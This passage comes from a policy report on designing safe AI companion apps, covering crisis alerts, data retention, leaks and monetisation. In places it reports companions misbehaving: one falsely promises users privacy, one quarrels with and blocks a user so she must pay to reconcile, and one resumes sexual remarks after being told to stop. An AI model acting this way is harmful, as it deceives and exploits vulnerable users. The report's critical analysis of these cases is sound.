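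### What parents and experts want

Yu and colleagues' study gives the best account of how people want operators to use this discretion. The researchers chose eight excerpts from 253 conversations donated by 11 Character.AI users aged 13 to 21. Between May and August 2025, they held 26 interviews in the United States, five of which were pilots. The main study had eight parents and 13 experts in developmental psychology. Each reviewed up to four excerpts in an interview that typically took two to three hours.

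The experts wanted operators to involve parents only in a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts or repeated self-harm. One said a fleeting mention might call for suggesting a hotline first, while a pattern might call for telling the parents. Another believed no young person would willingly use a platform that logged everything for their parents. For ordinary sadness or loneliness, the experts preferred that the companion suggest people and organisations that could help.

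Many parents wanted to be told about much more, including sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing characters. One wanted an alert "even if it's the most minor conversation". Another said that if her child mentioned suicide, "I want a text right now so I can help my child".

The two groups agreed that an alert should give context and advice on how to start a conversation, but leave out the raw transcript. Participants suggested including a short summary, a level of urgency and a note of whether the problem had come up before.

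The study is small, and four of its 13 experts completed only part of it. It also defined expertise loosely, since a relevant degree was enough to qualify and parents who were also experts counted as experts. The researchers interviewed no teenagers, whose reaction matters most here because an alert system works only if they keep talking.

In an invented example that uses OpenAI's rate, 120 of Wren's 80,000 users under 18 are at risk in a given week, and a detector that catches 90% finds 108 of them. If broad alerts lead half of the 120 to stop mentioning suicide on Wren, the detector can find at most 54, and the 60 who went quiet won't see the crisis line either. With a 1% error rate, the parents of about 800 other children could also receive a false alarm every week. Nobody knows whether broad alerts would stop half of at-risk users from disclosing or only a twentieth, but if it is half,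 the alerts would have to help the remaining families a great deal to make up for the loss.

This supports the experts' position on alerts. But parents are right that bullying is worth knowing about, and a companion can encourage a child to tell them. One expert suggested that the companion thank the child for sharing and ask whether they had ever talked to an important adult about it. The parent then hears about the bullying from the child, who decides what to say.

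### How ChatGPT's parental alerts work

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent receives safety alerts by default, according to Better Internet for Kids (2026). ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* explains that parents don't see transcripts. A teenager can unlink the accounts, but the parent is then notified, according to The Decoder. In August 2026 OpenAI added eating disorders to the alerts, which already covered suicide, self-harm and violence.

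Testers from Common Sense Media tried to find out what triggers an alert. They created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent, and posed as four invented teenagers in crisis in conversations lasting between five minutes and an hour. None of the conversations produced an alert, although every one contained explicit disclosures about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating.

Accounts that the testers had used for weeks did slightly better. One produced two alerts before the August launch, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. Another produced two after the launch, both within an hour of the testing on those topics. Neither of the later alerts gave the time of the conversation, and neither was repeated as the conversations continued.

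OpenAI responded that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and updated its help page to say so. Some of the test accounts had been linked for longer, so the delay explains only part of the result. The testers concluded that alerts depend more on a history of worrying conversations than on how serious any one message is, but four alerts are limited evidence for that. A parent who links an account will reasonably expect an explicit statement about suicide to trigger an alert, and in these tests it repeatedly did not.

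If the testers are right, the system looks for patterns and neglects single events. That would be a defensible way to reduce false alarms, but it could miss a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for a year and mentions suicide for the first time. Wren should send any explicit statement of intent to a reviewer, whatever the user's history. It should also test the alert when a parent links an account, and tell the parent and the teenager when the alert will start working.

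Alerts do nothing for children whose parents never link an account. Common Sense Media argues that parental controls fail to help most families because people don't understand them or don't use them. The crisis line and the companion's replies therefore have to work without a parent's involvement.

### Trusted contacts for adults

Most of Wren's users are adults, and telling their parents would usually be wrong. An adult can instead name a trusted contact whom the operator may reach in an emergency. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI announced plans for this feature and for easier access to emergency services.

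Dana might choose her sister as her emergency contact. Wren would ask the sister to accept, and would let Dana replace or remove her at any time. If a reviewer later found that Dana's life was in danger, Wren would tell Dana first, then send her sister a short message that left out what Dana had written: "Dana asked us to contact you if we were worried about her safety. Please call her now."

Dana's choice of contact may be outdated or made under pressure. She may still have an ex-boyfriend listed two years after the break-up, or a controlling partner may insist on being the contact. Wren can ask her to confirm the name every few months and let her remove it without the contact finding out.

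Many users will never name a trusted contact. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). A trusted contact might have helped her, but someone who hides her distress from everyone she knows may well not name one. The companion has to keep encouraging users like her to tell one person, and a good reviewer may be the only human who learns of the danger.

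### When home isn't safe

Common Sense Media's tests included an invented 14-year-old, Amara, who lived with an abusive father and asked for a plan to end her life. The tester playing her wrote, "If you contact my dad he will def kill me right now." Alerting her only linked parent could make things much worse, but she could die if no one was told.

An operator usually can't know whether a child's home is safe. Before sending an alert, it can look for signs of danger, such as earlier statements that the child is afraid of a parent. It can also ask the child, "Would it be safe for your dad to know about this?" Some children will say no because they are embarrassed, but a reviewer should still look for another adult, since dropping the matter could leave a child in danger without help. Wren can let children privately name a second adult for this purpose, perhaps an aunt or a school counsellor,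 when a parent links an account.

Adam's Law requires operators to tell children with linked accounts that a parent may receive a notice, and to tell them again when a parent does. The warning lets children decide what to reveal. Some will reveal less because of it, but a child who first learned about the notices from an angry parent would stop trusting anyone at Wren.

The content of an alert can be dangerous too. If a girl is in despair because her girlfriend left her, a summary that mentions the break-up reveals to her parents that she is gay. Wren's alerts should state the level of danger, when the conversation took place and what to do now, and leave the reasons for the child to explain.

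### When a child discloses abuse

If a child writes that her stepfather touches her at night, the companion should believe her, tell her that it isn't her fault and ask whether she is safe right now. It should offer a child abuse helpline. It must not promise to keep the secret. It also shouldn't press for details, because leading questions can muddle an account that investigators may need later.

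Wren should not alert a linked parent automatically in such a case. The linked account may belong to the abuser, and a mother shocked by the news may confront him that evening. A reviewer trained in child protection should decide whether to contact the authorities who handle abuse. Duties to report abuse vary by place and profession, so the operator needs legal advice before the first case arrives.

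There is little good evidence on how companions handle such disclosures. In *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, Moylan and Doherty (2025) had eight mental health professionals talk to Replika and to Wysa, a mental health chatbot, while playing their own clients. A crisis line volunteer used a scenario involving child sexual abuse and suicidal thoughts. The group found the chatbots' care generic and many of the replies likely to do harm. The participants averaged less than two years' experience and were recruited in 2023, so the study is weak evidence about current models. Companies could run a similar test cheaply before launch, with crisis line staff playing the callers.

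### Threats to other people

Some state laws also require protocols for users who threaten violence. These threats are harder to detect than suicidal thoughts because violence is so common in fiction. A user who spends an hour planning to poison a character is usually role-playing.

Real plans are also much rarer. Suppose 20 of Wren's million users are seriously planning to hurt someone in a given week, and a detector catches 18 of them. Even with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would flag about 1,000 people with no such plans. Fewer than 2% of its alerts would be correct, which is too few to justify any operator reporting people to the police on that basis.

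When a user threatens someone, a reviewer should look for a real target, a means and a time. "I hate my manager" includes only a target, while "He leaves at six and I'll be in the car park with my dad's gun" includes all three. In that case, the companion should refuse to help with the plan and try to calm the user, but it shouldn't have to handle the situation alone. The reviewer should contact the police rather than a relative, who may be unable to stop the user or may be the person in danger.

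### Calling the police

Sending police or an ambulance should be the last resort when a user is at risk of suicide. An unexpected visit can frighten someone who is already desperate and reveal their state to housemates or neighbours. It can turn violent if officers misread the situation. The operator may also have the wrong address. If Wren sent the police to everyone its weaker detector flagged, it would send them to 9,985 people a week who weren't at risk. Some users would hear about it and never mention suicide to a chatbot again.

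OpenAI's policy on contacting authorities has been unclear. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it might be "very reasonable for us to call authorities" when a young person is seriously discussing suicide and the company can't reach the parents. ConsumerAffairs reported that OpenAI had not released a written policy at the time on which authorities it would call or what would prompt a call. The Decoder nonetheless described the warning system as alerting emergency services if necessary.

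*Raine v. OpenAI* is partly a dispute about a referral that nobody made. eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens* reports the lawsuit's allegations that Adam Raine told ChatGPT nobody else knew of his suicide attempts, and that ChatGPT thanked him for his trust. His mother says that it knew he was suicidal "with a plan" and did nothing. OpenAI says the chatbot repeatedly directed him to help. If so, the company repeated step 3 without moving to step 5 or 6. If the allegations are true, a reviewer who saw the conversations would have had strong grounds to contact his parents.

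The case shows why the response can't stop at step 3 when a person reports previous attempts and a current plan. It doesn't show that operators should call someone whenever a user mentions suicide. Wren's written threshold for outside contact could be either a stated intention to die, together with a means or a time, or an attempt already under way. A reviewer would have to confirm that the threshold had been met, and a second would have to agree if there were time. Wren would first call a safe parent or another named adult for a child, and the trusted contact for an adult. It would call emergency services if nobody answered within a few minutes or if the danger was immediate.

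With any such threshold, some people who never mention a plan will die, and others will get a visit they didn't need. When users sign up, Wren should tell them in plain language what would lead it to contact someone. After each contact, it should ask the user what happened and let them dispute the decision. Otherwise it would learn only about the cases where it should have contacted someone and didn't.

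## Deciding what to remember, store and delete

Wren can notice that someone's messages are getting darker, or show them to a reviewer, only if it has kept some record of them. That record can also leak, pass to a new owner or help the product persuade the person it came from. The operator has to decide separately what the companion may recall in later conversations, what the company stores, and what the company uses to train models. A button marked "delete" may affect only one of these.

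### Where a conversation goes

When Dana tells Theo about her failed exam, Wren saves the message in a transcript so Dana can reread it. The model itself stores nothing. Each time Dana writes, the software sends the model a new block of text containing the operator's instructions, her recent messages and anything useful from earlier conversations.

The software can find that earlier material by searching old transcripts for passages close in meaning to what Dana has just written, using an index that represents each passage as a list of numbers. Alternatively, a model can read each conversation and write short notes, such as "failed exam, hasn't told friends". Notes are easier to show to users, but they lose context. If Dana had been writing a story about a student who failed, the same note might wrongly describe her for months.

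A user profile adds guesses and scores, such as the user's likely age, chance of renewing a subscription or risk of self-harm. Character.AI seems to have kept something similar. Bradbury (2026) reports in *Private chats could be part of this AI company’s bankruptcy sale* that an early proposal to sell the company's data included internal risk scores, IP addresses and locations.

If Dana deletes the conversation, a carelessly built system removes only the transcript. The note remains, so a week later Theo asks about the resit. The scores remain too, and Dana probably never knew about them. To prevent this, Wren should record which messages each note, index entry and score came from. When Dana deletes a message, the system can then delete or recalculate everything that depended on it.

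Training is harder to undo. Wren can delete Dana's chat from its training files, but that doesn't change a model already trained on it. One conversation usually has little effect on a model, though models sometimes reproduce unusual passages from their training data. The only sure way to remove the chat's influence is to retrain the model without it, which is expensive.

### What memory adds and what it risks

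Memory saves people from repeating themselves and can improve a companion's help. If Dana mentions that she has stopped sleeping, a companion that knows about the resit can ask whether the two are connected. Memory also matters for safety, because some people reveal a crisis only through a series of hints.

The same notes can show how to influence her. Theo could remind her that she came home crying the last time she went out only because Wren had kept that detail. The California Senate Judiciary Committee says companion chatbots track users' "intimate details and preferences", and those details include what users fear.

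It is less clear that memory deepens attachment. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, giving the model access to earlier chats made little difference. But some teenagers on Reddit copied old conversations into new accounts after losing a companion, so a long shared history evidently matters to some people. Nobody seems to have measured its effect over a year or more.

Memory can also weaken safeguards. The software adds retrieved memories to the model's input alongside the operator's rules. If the notes say that Dana likes Theo to be jealous, and the retrieved passages show him sulking about Priya, the model may continue that pattern even if a line in the rules forbids it. Wren should therefore test companions with months of realistic memories loaded. It should also check each new note before saving it, and reject any that record rule-breaking as a user preference.

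Wren can keep much of the benefit by separating the companion's memory from its safety records. Theo would remember what Dana would expect a friend to know, in a list she could read and correct. Theo would need her agreement to keep notes on health, sex or money. The crisis detector would keep its own short-lived flags, which Theo could not read and the marketing team could not use. If the flags showed a decline, the detector would send Theo only a prompt to ask how she was.

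### What the rules require

New York's S9051B, California's Adam's Law and China's interim measures deal with different parts of the problem. The table draws on the bill text from the New York State Senate, the enacted text on GovBuddy and the summary by Latham & Watkins.

| | New York | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users covered | Minors, and adults who haven't passed an age check | Children | All ages |
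| Recall | No use of health or personal matters from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago | Off by default; only a linked parent can turn it on | No specific limit |
| Storage and deletion | No limit on storing chats | No deadline for deleting chats; some crisis records kept for at least three years | Users can copy and delete their chat history; operators must keep network logs and records of major safety risks |
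| Training | No specific rule, but a court can order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it | Children's data may serve only listed purposes, such as providing the product or protecting safety | Separate consent to train on sensitive personal information, unless other laws provide otherwise |

New York restricts only the use of old information, so an operator could obey this rule while storing every child's chats for ever. The rule also has no safety exception, so a crisis detector that reads last week's messages during today's conversation might count as an unsafe feature. An operator could argue that a detector is not part of the companion if it never affects the replies, but Wren's detector does when it prompts Theo to ask a question. Until the attorney general clarifies this, Wren could have the detector send worrying cases to a reviewer in New York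 without involving Theo, which is legally safer but slower for the user.

California's definition of memory excludes information needed to keep a child safe, identify a user or apply the user's preferences, so a companion could remember a peanut allergy. The law also lets operators store conversations that users aged 16 and 17 can choose to continue, provided the operators don't use those conversations to build lasting profiles.

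The law has no such allowance for younger children, which suggests that reopening yesterday's chat may count as memory for them. If so, a 15-year-old whose session ended while he was talking about his parents' divorce could reread the conversation the next day, but his companion couldn't continue it unless a parent had turned memory on. This would be an unfortunate result of combining two protections, and Wren should explain it when a parent links an account.

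An earlier version of the Californian bill included an "ephemeral mode" that, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it, would permanently delete a child's conversations, logs and personal input from the operator's systems within 48 hours. This mode would have been the default unless a parent consented to memory. The final law turns memory off but sets no deadline for deletion, so the operator can still store conversations that the companion no longer uses. Many parents who see "memory: off" will assume that the chat has been deleted.

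Deletion after 48 hours would have limited the damage from leaks, but it would have made slowly developing crises harder to detect. If a user hinted at distress on Monday, Thursday and Sunday, the system would have deleted each message before the next arrived. A longer deadline, with an exception for safety flags, would have been a better compromise than no deadline.

Europe's general privacy law, the GDPR, requires a legal basis for each use of personal data, so a company that has a legal basis for processing a message to answer it still needs one for training on it. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million, finding that the company had not identified a legal basis for its processing, had given users an inadequate privacy notice and had lacked age checks. The authority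 also opened an inquiry into how Luka had trained its model.

### Asking before training

China's consent rule covers only sensitive information, which is hard to separate from the rest of a companion chat. For example, a remark about missing dinner may reveal an eating disorder. Wren would do better to ask before training on any private chat, and to leave the training setting off until the user agrees. Users who refuse should keep all the same features.

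In Undark's *AI Chatbots Need Guardrails to Protect Users' Mental Health*, Ranjit Singh and Livia Garofalo of the research institute Data & Society go further. They want operators to delete data by default and to train on private, high-risk conversations only with explicit consent that users can withdraw. Users who withdraw consent can keep a chat out of the next model, but it is hard to remove the chat from a model already trained on it. Wren should explain this limit when it asks for consent.

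Requiring consent can make it harder to build crisis detectors, which need realistic examples, because people in crisis may be the least likely to volunteer them. Wren could use conversations that former users donate, as Yu and colleagues did for their study, and pay crisis workers to write others. The resulting detector may still be worse at recognising people who would never donate.

A company that trains a model on data it had no right to use also risks losing the model. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the court should pause the sale of Character.AI's models until it knows how the company built them. No court has found that Character.AI used data unlawfully, but New York's remedy of destroying algorithms gives every operator a reason to record what went into each model.

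### How chats get out

Companion apps have already exposed intimate material. In 2024 a hacker took data from Muah.AI, a site offering sexual companions, including 1.9 million email addresses, along with prompts users had written. Anyone who can match an email address to a sexual fantasy could use them for blackmail. In 2025 the security news site Cybernews reported that two apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, had left more than 43 million messages open to anyone who found the server.

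Cybernews found another exposure in October 2026 at 302.ai, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. An open storage folder held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026). Nobody has confirmed that criminals copied the files. 302.ai isn't a companion app, but a small companion operator might well rent its model through a similar middleman, and its users' chats could then leak from a company they had never heard of.

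Ordinary website tools can also expose chats to other companies. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) examined 42 general, health, legal and education chatbots and found that 21 sent conversation titles to outside tracking companies and nine sent users' exact prompts. A title such as "Telling my husband about the affair" reveals a lot even without the rest of the chat. Many of the chatbots also sent email addresses, which let a tracking company connect a conversation to a person.

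Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, found similar leaks at several of the nine prominent services they examined. Some services also put conversations at web addresses that anyone with the link could open, so a tracker that received the address could read the whole exchange. Neither team studied companion apps, but any app that loads the same scripts runs the same risk. Encrypting the connection doesn't help, because the scripts read the page after the browser has decrypted it. Wren should keep outside scripts off every screen that shows a conversation. If Dana deletes a chat, Wren has no practical way to make sure a tracking company deletes its copy.

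### When the company is sold

Character.AI stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). When the company went bankrupt, that archive became an asset it could sell. The first proposed sale covered chats from more than 21 million US accounts, including those registered to minors. It placed no privacy limits on the buyer, according to Hong's *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026), and 42 attorneys general objected.

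The terms have since improved. Bradbury reports that, according to Character.AI, the buyer will receive adults' chats if the court approves, but not under-18 accounts or their data. This exclusion can protect only the children the company has identified as under 18, and the states believe it missed many. The court has also ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). Adults can still delete their accounts, but someone who last logged in two years ago may not know that their chats could be sold.

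Some users had been told that this wouldn't happen. A Justice Department filing quotes a Character.AI chatbot as promising, "I won't share anything from our conversation unless you give the okay," and calls the company's actual privacy policy "ambiguous" (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). A language model can easily make up a reassuring answer like this. When a user asks Theo who can read their chats, Wren should replace his reply with a fixed statement that its lawyers have checked.

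Wren can also promise that chats will move to a new owner only if the user agrees. This promise is worth making, but a US bankruptcy court can approve a sale that departs from a privacy policy after an ombudsman has reviewed the sale. Deleting chats on time protects users better, because a buyer can't acquire deleted chats.

### A retention schedule

A retention schedule lists each kind of record with a reason for keeping it and a date for deleting it. Apart from California's three years, the periods below are judgements that Wren's operator would need to check against local law.

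| Record | Purpose | Period | Who has access | What triggers deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | Rereading and continuing conversations | 90 days, or longer if the user saves them | The user; staff only for a support request or safety review | The user deletes them, the period ends or the account closes |
| Memories | Continuity | 12 months after the companion last used them | The user and the companion | The user deletes the memory or its source chat, the period ends or the account closes |
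| Safety flags: date, type and severity, without the text | Noticing patterns | 30 days | The detector and safety reviewers | The period ends |
| Crisis records: relevant messages and what Wren did | Follow-up, complaints and legal duties | 12 months; at least three years where California's rule applies | Named reviewers, with every viewing logged | The period ends and no legal duty remains |
| Payment data: dates and amounts | Refunds, disputes and tax | As long as tax law requires | Finance staff, who can't see chats | The tax period ends |

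If Wren's million users each receive 200 replies a week, the company will produce about 10.4 billion replies a year. With a 90-day limit, it would hold about 2.6 billion at any time. After three years, that would be about a twelfth of what it would have held without a limit, so a thief or a buyer would get much less. The proportion would rise as users saved conversations.

Some people will lose chats they wanted to keep, perhaps including their last conversations about a dying parent. Wren should show the deletion date on each chat and let users save it with one tap or download a copy. It should not have the companion plead with users to keep their shared history.

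When a chat expires, Theo keeps the memories drawn from it. Otherwise Theo would forget the name of Dana's sister every three months. When Dana deletes a chat herself, its memories are deleted too, because she may be trying to make Theo forget. Safety flags still remain for the rest of their 30 days, since a person planning suicide may delete the messages that show it. Wren should tell users that these flags remain.

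Backups need a deletion date too. If Wren overwrites them every 30 days, a deleted chat can remain in them for up to a month, and Wren should say so on its deletion page. Wren can keep yearly totals longer. California requires annual reports on crisis referrals from July 2027, and these must not include personal information, so Wren can count its referrals and then delete the flags.

### A 16-year-old asks for deletion

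Suppose that in August 2027 Maya, a 16-year-old in California, tells her companion, Wren, that she plans to kill herself that night. A reviewer judges the threat credible and imminent, and Wren notifies her mother. Maya is safe but furious, and a week later she asks Wren to delete everything.

Wren can't do all of it. Under Adam's Law, once Wren has notified a parent of such a threat, it must keep any record of a conversation that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of it for at least three years. It also can't delete Maya's account while the account is associated with that record. The duty covers only those conversations, so keeping her whole history to be safe would go well beyond it.

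Wren should therefore take these steps:

1. Close the account to ordinary use, cancel any subscription and stop all messages, so that nothing draws Maya back.
2. Delete her other chats, the companion's memories, her profile and any training copies.
3. Move the conversations it must keep into a separate encrypted store that the companion can't reach.
4. Tell Maya what remains, why, who can open it and when Wren will delete it.

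The notice could read: "We've deleted everything except two conversations from 3 August. California law requires us to keep those until at least August 2030. Only our safety team can open them, but a parent may be able to request a copy." The last sentence will be unwelcome, but Adam's Law preserves parents' existing right to request a child's data, and Maya should know that before she assumes the record is secret. If the record could put her in danger at home, Wren needs legal advice before it answers a parent's request.

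It is safer for Wren to keep a closed account containing almost nothing than to separate the record from the account and delete the account. A record that nobody can connect to Maya would be of little use to her family or an investigator.

The result might have been different if Wren had connected Maya to a crisis line without telling her mother. The law requires operators to keep records only if a notice has gone out or they know that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves. Read literally, this wouldn't cover a call to the crisis line alone, so Wren could delete everything once the danger had passed and its own safety review was complete. The same threat can oddly leave a three-year record or none, and operators shouldn't let that difference decide how they respond to a suicidal child.

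### When a court orders a company to keep chats

A lawsuit can also override a promise to delete. In May 2025 a US judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered chats that users had deleted themselves, which OpenAI normally removed within 30 days. Nearly all of those users had nothing to do with the case. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended that September, but it still had to keep what it had already preserved.

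Courts have good reasons for such orders. In a case like Adam Raine's, the chats may be the best evidence of what happened, and a company facing a lawsuit shouldn't be able to destroy them. But an order that covers every user exposes millions of people when the dispute is about only a few. Wren should ask the court to limit any order to the relevant accounts or to a sample. It should store the preserved chats separately from its working systems and tell the affected users if the court allows it.

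The delete button should come with an honest promise: "We'll remove this within 30 days unless a law or court order requires us to keep it." The 2025 court order did not cover customers who used OpenAI's models under agreements not to store their data. For companion apps too, the surest way to keep a chat out of a later lawsuit is not to store it.

### Encryption and storage on the phone

Most services encrypt stored chats, which helps if someone steals a drive. Encryption doesn't necessarily help if an engineer leaves a storage folder open to the public, because the system may decrypt the files for anyone who requests them. It also doesn't stop the operator, a new owner or a court from reading the chats, since the company holds the key.

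Wren could instead encrypt each history with a key that exists only on the user's phone. Anyone who obtained Wren's copy could not read it. To generate a reply, the server would still need each message, and any memories the phone sent with it, in readable form, so users would have to trust Wren not to keep readable copies. If Dana lost her phone and had no recovery key, she would lose her history with Theo.

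Running the model on the phone as well would keep the whole conversation away from the operator. But phones can run only fairly small models, which may be worse at recognising hints that a user is suicidal. If the operator discovered that a model encouraged self-harm, it couldn't remove that model from phones that were offline or never updated. Keeping everything on the phone also doesn't protect a user whose violent boyfriend knows her passcode.

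With these designs, Wren can still check single messages while its server processes them. To notice a pattern over weeks, it needs either the short-lived flags in the schedule or a detector on the phone, which a user could disable. A human reviewer can read messages only if the phone sends them. Wren could have the app send the last 20 messages when the detector finds a severe risk, but this is an exception to the privacy it has promised, so users must know about it when they choose the setting.

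Adults should be able to keep their history only on their phone, because someone who fears exposure most may otherwise tell nobody. They should understand that Wren is then more likely to miss a slow decline. Children's chats are better kept on the server for a short time, because Wren must be able to respond to a credible threat and preserve the record when the law requires it.

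## Preventing financial and sexual exploitation

The history a companion keeps can show when a user is loneliest and so most willing to pay for company. An operator can exploit that itself, or leave users exposed to scammers and to people who publish abusive characters. Children also face sexual exploitation through the companion's replies and through image tools. The operator's own selling is the easiest of these problems to fix, because the operator can change it without anyone else's cooperation.

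### How attachment turns into spending

*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five popular companion apps from sign-up to cancellation in November 2025 and recorded 276 dark patterns. All five apps waited until users tried to use a feature before telling them it cost money. Paradot announced that it was creating memories, then showed a subscription offer when the user tried to read them. Replika displayed the companion's avatar behind its subscription screens, so users had to turn down the offer in front of the companion.

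The count involves judgement. The researchers disagreed about 23 of the patterns, including a character's thank-you message for a purchase. They also didn't measure how much anyone overspent.

All five apps had their own currency, which makes prices harder to see. Suppose a virtual necklace costs 300 gems and the smallest pack is 500 gems for $4.99. The necklace seems to cost about $3, but the buyer has to pay $4.99. The 200 gems left over are too few to buy another necklace, which gives the buyer a reason to come back for more.

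One woman told Chen and Hiniker that her AI boyfriend would angrily block her during arguments. Winning him back used up her free messages, and then she had to pay for more. The company may not have planned this. Users end up paying to reconcile if one team trains a model that starts quarrels and another sets the message limit.

Locked messages have a close parallel outside companion apps. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that Sendit, a messaging app for children and teenagers, sent users fake provocative messages and then sold them subscriptions to find out who had written them. The operator of a companion app wouldn't need to invent a sender, because its own model writes the messages.

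On Wren, these tactics and the rules against them might look like this:

| Tactic | What it could look like | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Paid intimacy | Theo becomes affectionate, then a price appears | Sell features from a price page, never a warmer companion |
| Gifts | Theo hints that nobody has ever bought him a present | The companion never asks for a purchase |
| Locked messages | "Theo left you a voice note" opens a payment screen | Never charge for opening a message already sent |
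| Message limits | A quarrel uses up the free allowance | Don't sell extra messages one pack at a time |
| Timed renewals | An offer arrives after a break-up | Fix the renewal date at purchase and send reminders by email |

Apps can also use sexual content to lure users back. Linky, another of the apps that Rauh and colleagues examined, sent their test account dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive. A woman in Chen and Hiniker's study told her companion to stop making sexual remarks, and it apologised but then started again. As with romance, only an adult user should be able to initiate sexual content. If she asks the companion to stop, sexual content should stay off until she turns it back on herself.

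### Rules for selling

Wren's main rule should be that the companion never sells anything. The simplest way to enforce this is to keep prices, purchases and renewal dates out of the model's input and give the model no way to open a payment screen. The model can still make up a plea for money, so the output check should block such pleas. If Dana asks Theo what the paid plan includes, the app can show her a link to the price page. Some users enjoy buying their companion a jacket and having the companion notice, so Wren can tell the model that Theo is wearing a new jacket without telling it that Dana paid.

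Prices shouldn't depend on a user's distress either. Wren should charge everyone in a country the same price and give its sales system no access to chats, memories or safety flags. It should also show no offers during conversations, because pausing them only when a user is upset would require the sales system to know who is upset. An auditor could check this by running one cheerful account and one grieving account for a month and comparing the offers they receive.

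A flat subscription limits how much a user can spend, but selling extras such as outfits and images doesn't. Suppose 10,000 Wren users buy extras and spend an average of $12 a month, or $120,000 in total. If 200 of them spend $300 each, they account for half of that total. Some can afford it and some can't, and Wren has no decent way to find out which. It should show each user's monthly total in real money before every purchase and start everyone with a cap, perhaps $50 a month. Adults could raise the cap, but the increase would take effect the next day, as with time limits.

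Refunds should be equally simple. Wren could refund any extra within 14 days without asking why, since nobody should have to tell customer support that she bought something because she was lonely. Some people will use an outfit for two weeks and then claim their money back, but this costs the company little. Generating images uses computing power, so Wren might refund only images that haven't been generated yet. Wren should fully refund purchases that children make without a parent's permission.

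Users need to see clear subscription terms before they become attached to a companion. PYMNTS's *FTC Widens Subscription Crackdown* describes a case in which the company Nebula allegedly promoted a personalised reading for $5 while the fine print included a charge of $45 every 30 days. The FTC expects the recurring charge, renewal schedule and cancellation deadline to be as prominent as the offer. Wren's trial button could say "Free for 7 days, then $9.99 a month", with the cancellation deadline directly underneath.

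### What the law adds

The rules that specifically cover companions and spending mostly protect children. From July 2027, Adam's Law will require operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from soliciting gifts, in-app purchases or other spending "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship", according to the enacted text on GovBuddy. This clearly covers "Buy me the ring or I'll have to go" but may not cover "I'd look great in that ring", so an operator could comply with the law and still leave a good deal of pressure in place.

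In China, parents must be able to restrict a child's top-ups and spending, according to Latham & Watkins. A spending limit reduces the possible loss however the companion asks for money, but only if a parent sets one. Wren should offer the same control and set children's spending limit to zero until a parent changes it.

For adults in the United States, the closest guidance is the FTC's *Succor Borne Every Minute*, which agency staff published in 2024. It warns companies not to use people's attachment to a bot to get them to pay for more services, or to manipulate them when they try to cancel. Staff guidance isn't binding, but the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices still applies.

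Advertising can exploit lonely people too. In January 2025 three advocacy groups asked the FTC to investigate Replika's owner, Luka, alleging that it aimed its marketing at vulnerable people and promised therapeutic benefits without clinical validation (Tech Justice Law Project, *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint Over AI Chatbot*, 2025). The complaint does not prove these allegations. But Guingrich and Graziano's trial found no significant overall effect of Replika on loneliness, so an operator that advertises a cure for loneliness needs much better evidence than the field has produced.

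Adam's Law also bars operators from selling personal information from a child's chats, using it to target advertising, or showing children ads based on their activity across other companies' services. Operators must clearly label every ad. They may still choose ads by a child's age, rough location and device, and by any interest in goods or services that the child expresses during the session.

A boy who says he needs football boots can therefore see an ad for them. A girl who says she hates her skin shouldn't see an ad for acne cream, but the exception seems to allow one if she adds that she wants to buy a cream. Wren could avoid such distinctions by showing children no ads, though it would lose some revenue and might have to offer free users less. For adults, it should keep ads outside the conversation and never accept payment for a companion's recommendation.

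### Sexual exploitation of children

In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general warned AI companies about sexual conversations with children. The Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025) says Meta had approved bots for sexualised role-play with children as young as eight. PPC Land's *US attorneys general target AI companies for child safety failures* describes tests of Character.AI in which a character called "CEO" held explicit conversations with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Better age checks wouldn't have prevented these conversations, because the accounts were already registered as children's.

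In a statement quoted in Route Fifty's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026), Character.AI responded to the lawsuit by describing its ban on open-ended chat for minors as "going much further than the law requires." But a company can reverse a voluntary measure, and the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) raises the concern that a buyer could reverse this one.

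eSafety's *AI companions* warns that highly sexualised conversations with AI companions can weaken children's understanding of how unknown adults should behave, and so make it easier for predators to groom them. This is plausible, but the regulator gives no figures for how often it happens.

Preventing a model from generating sexual images of children starts with its training data. Developers can compare images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material and remove the matches, but this misses new material. They should also keep pictures of children out of the training data of any model that can produce nudity, because a model can combine the two even if it learned them separately. An operator that licenses its model can't clean the data itself, but it can ask the supplier how the data was cleaned and choose another supplier if the answer is vague.

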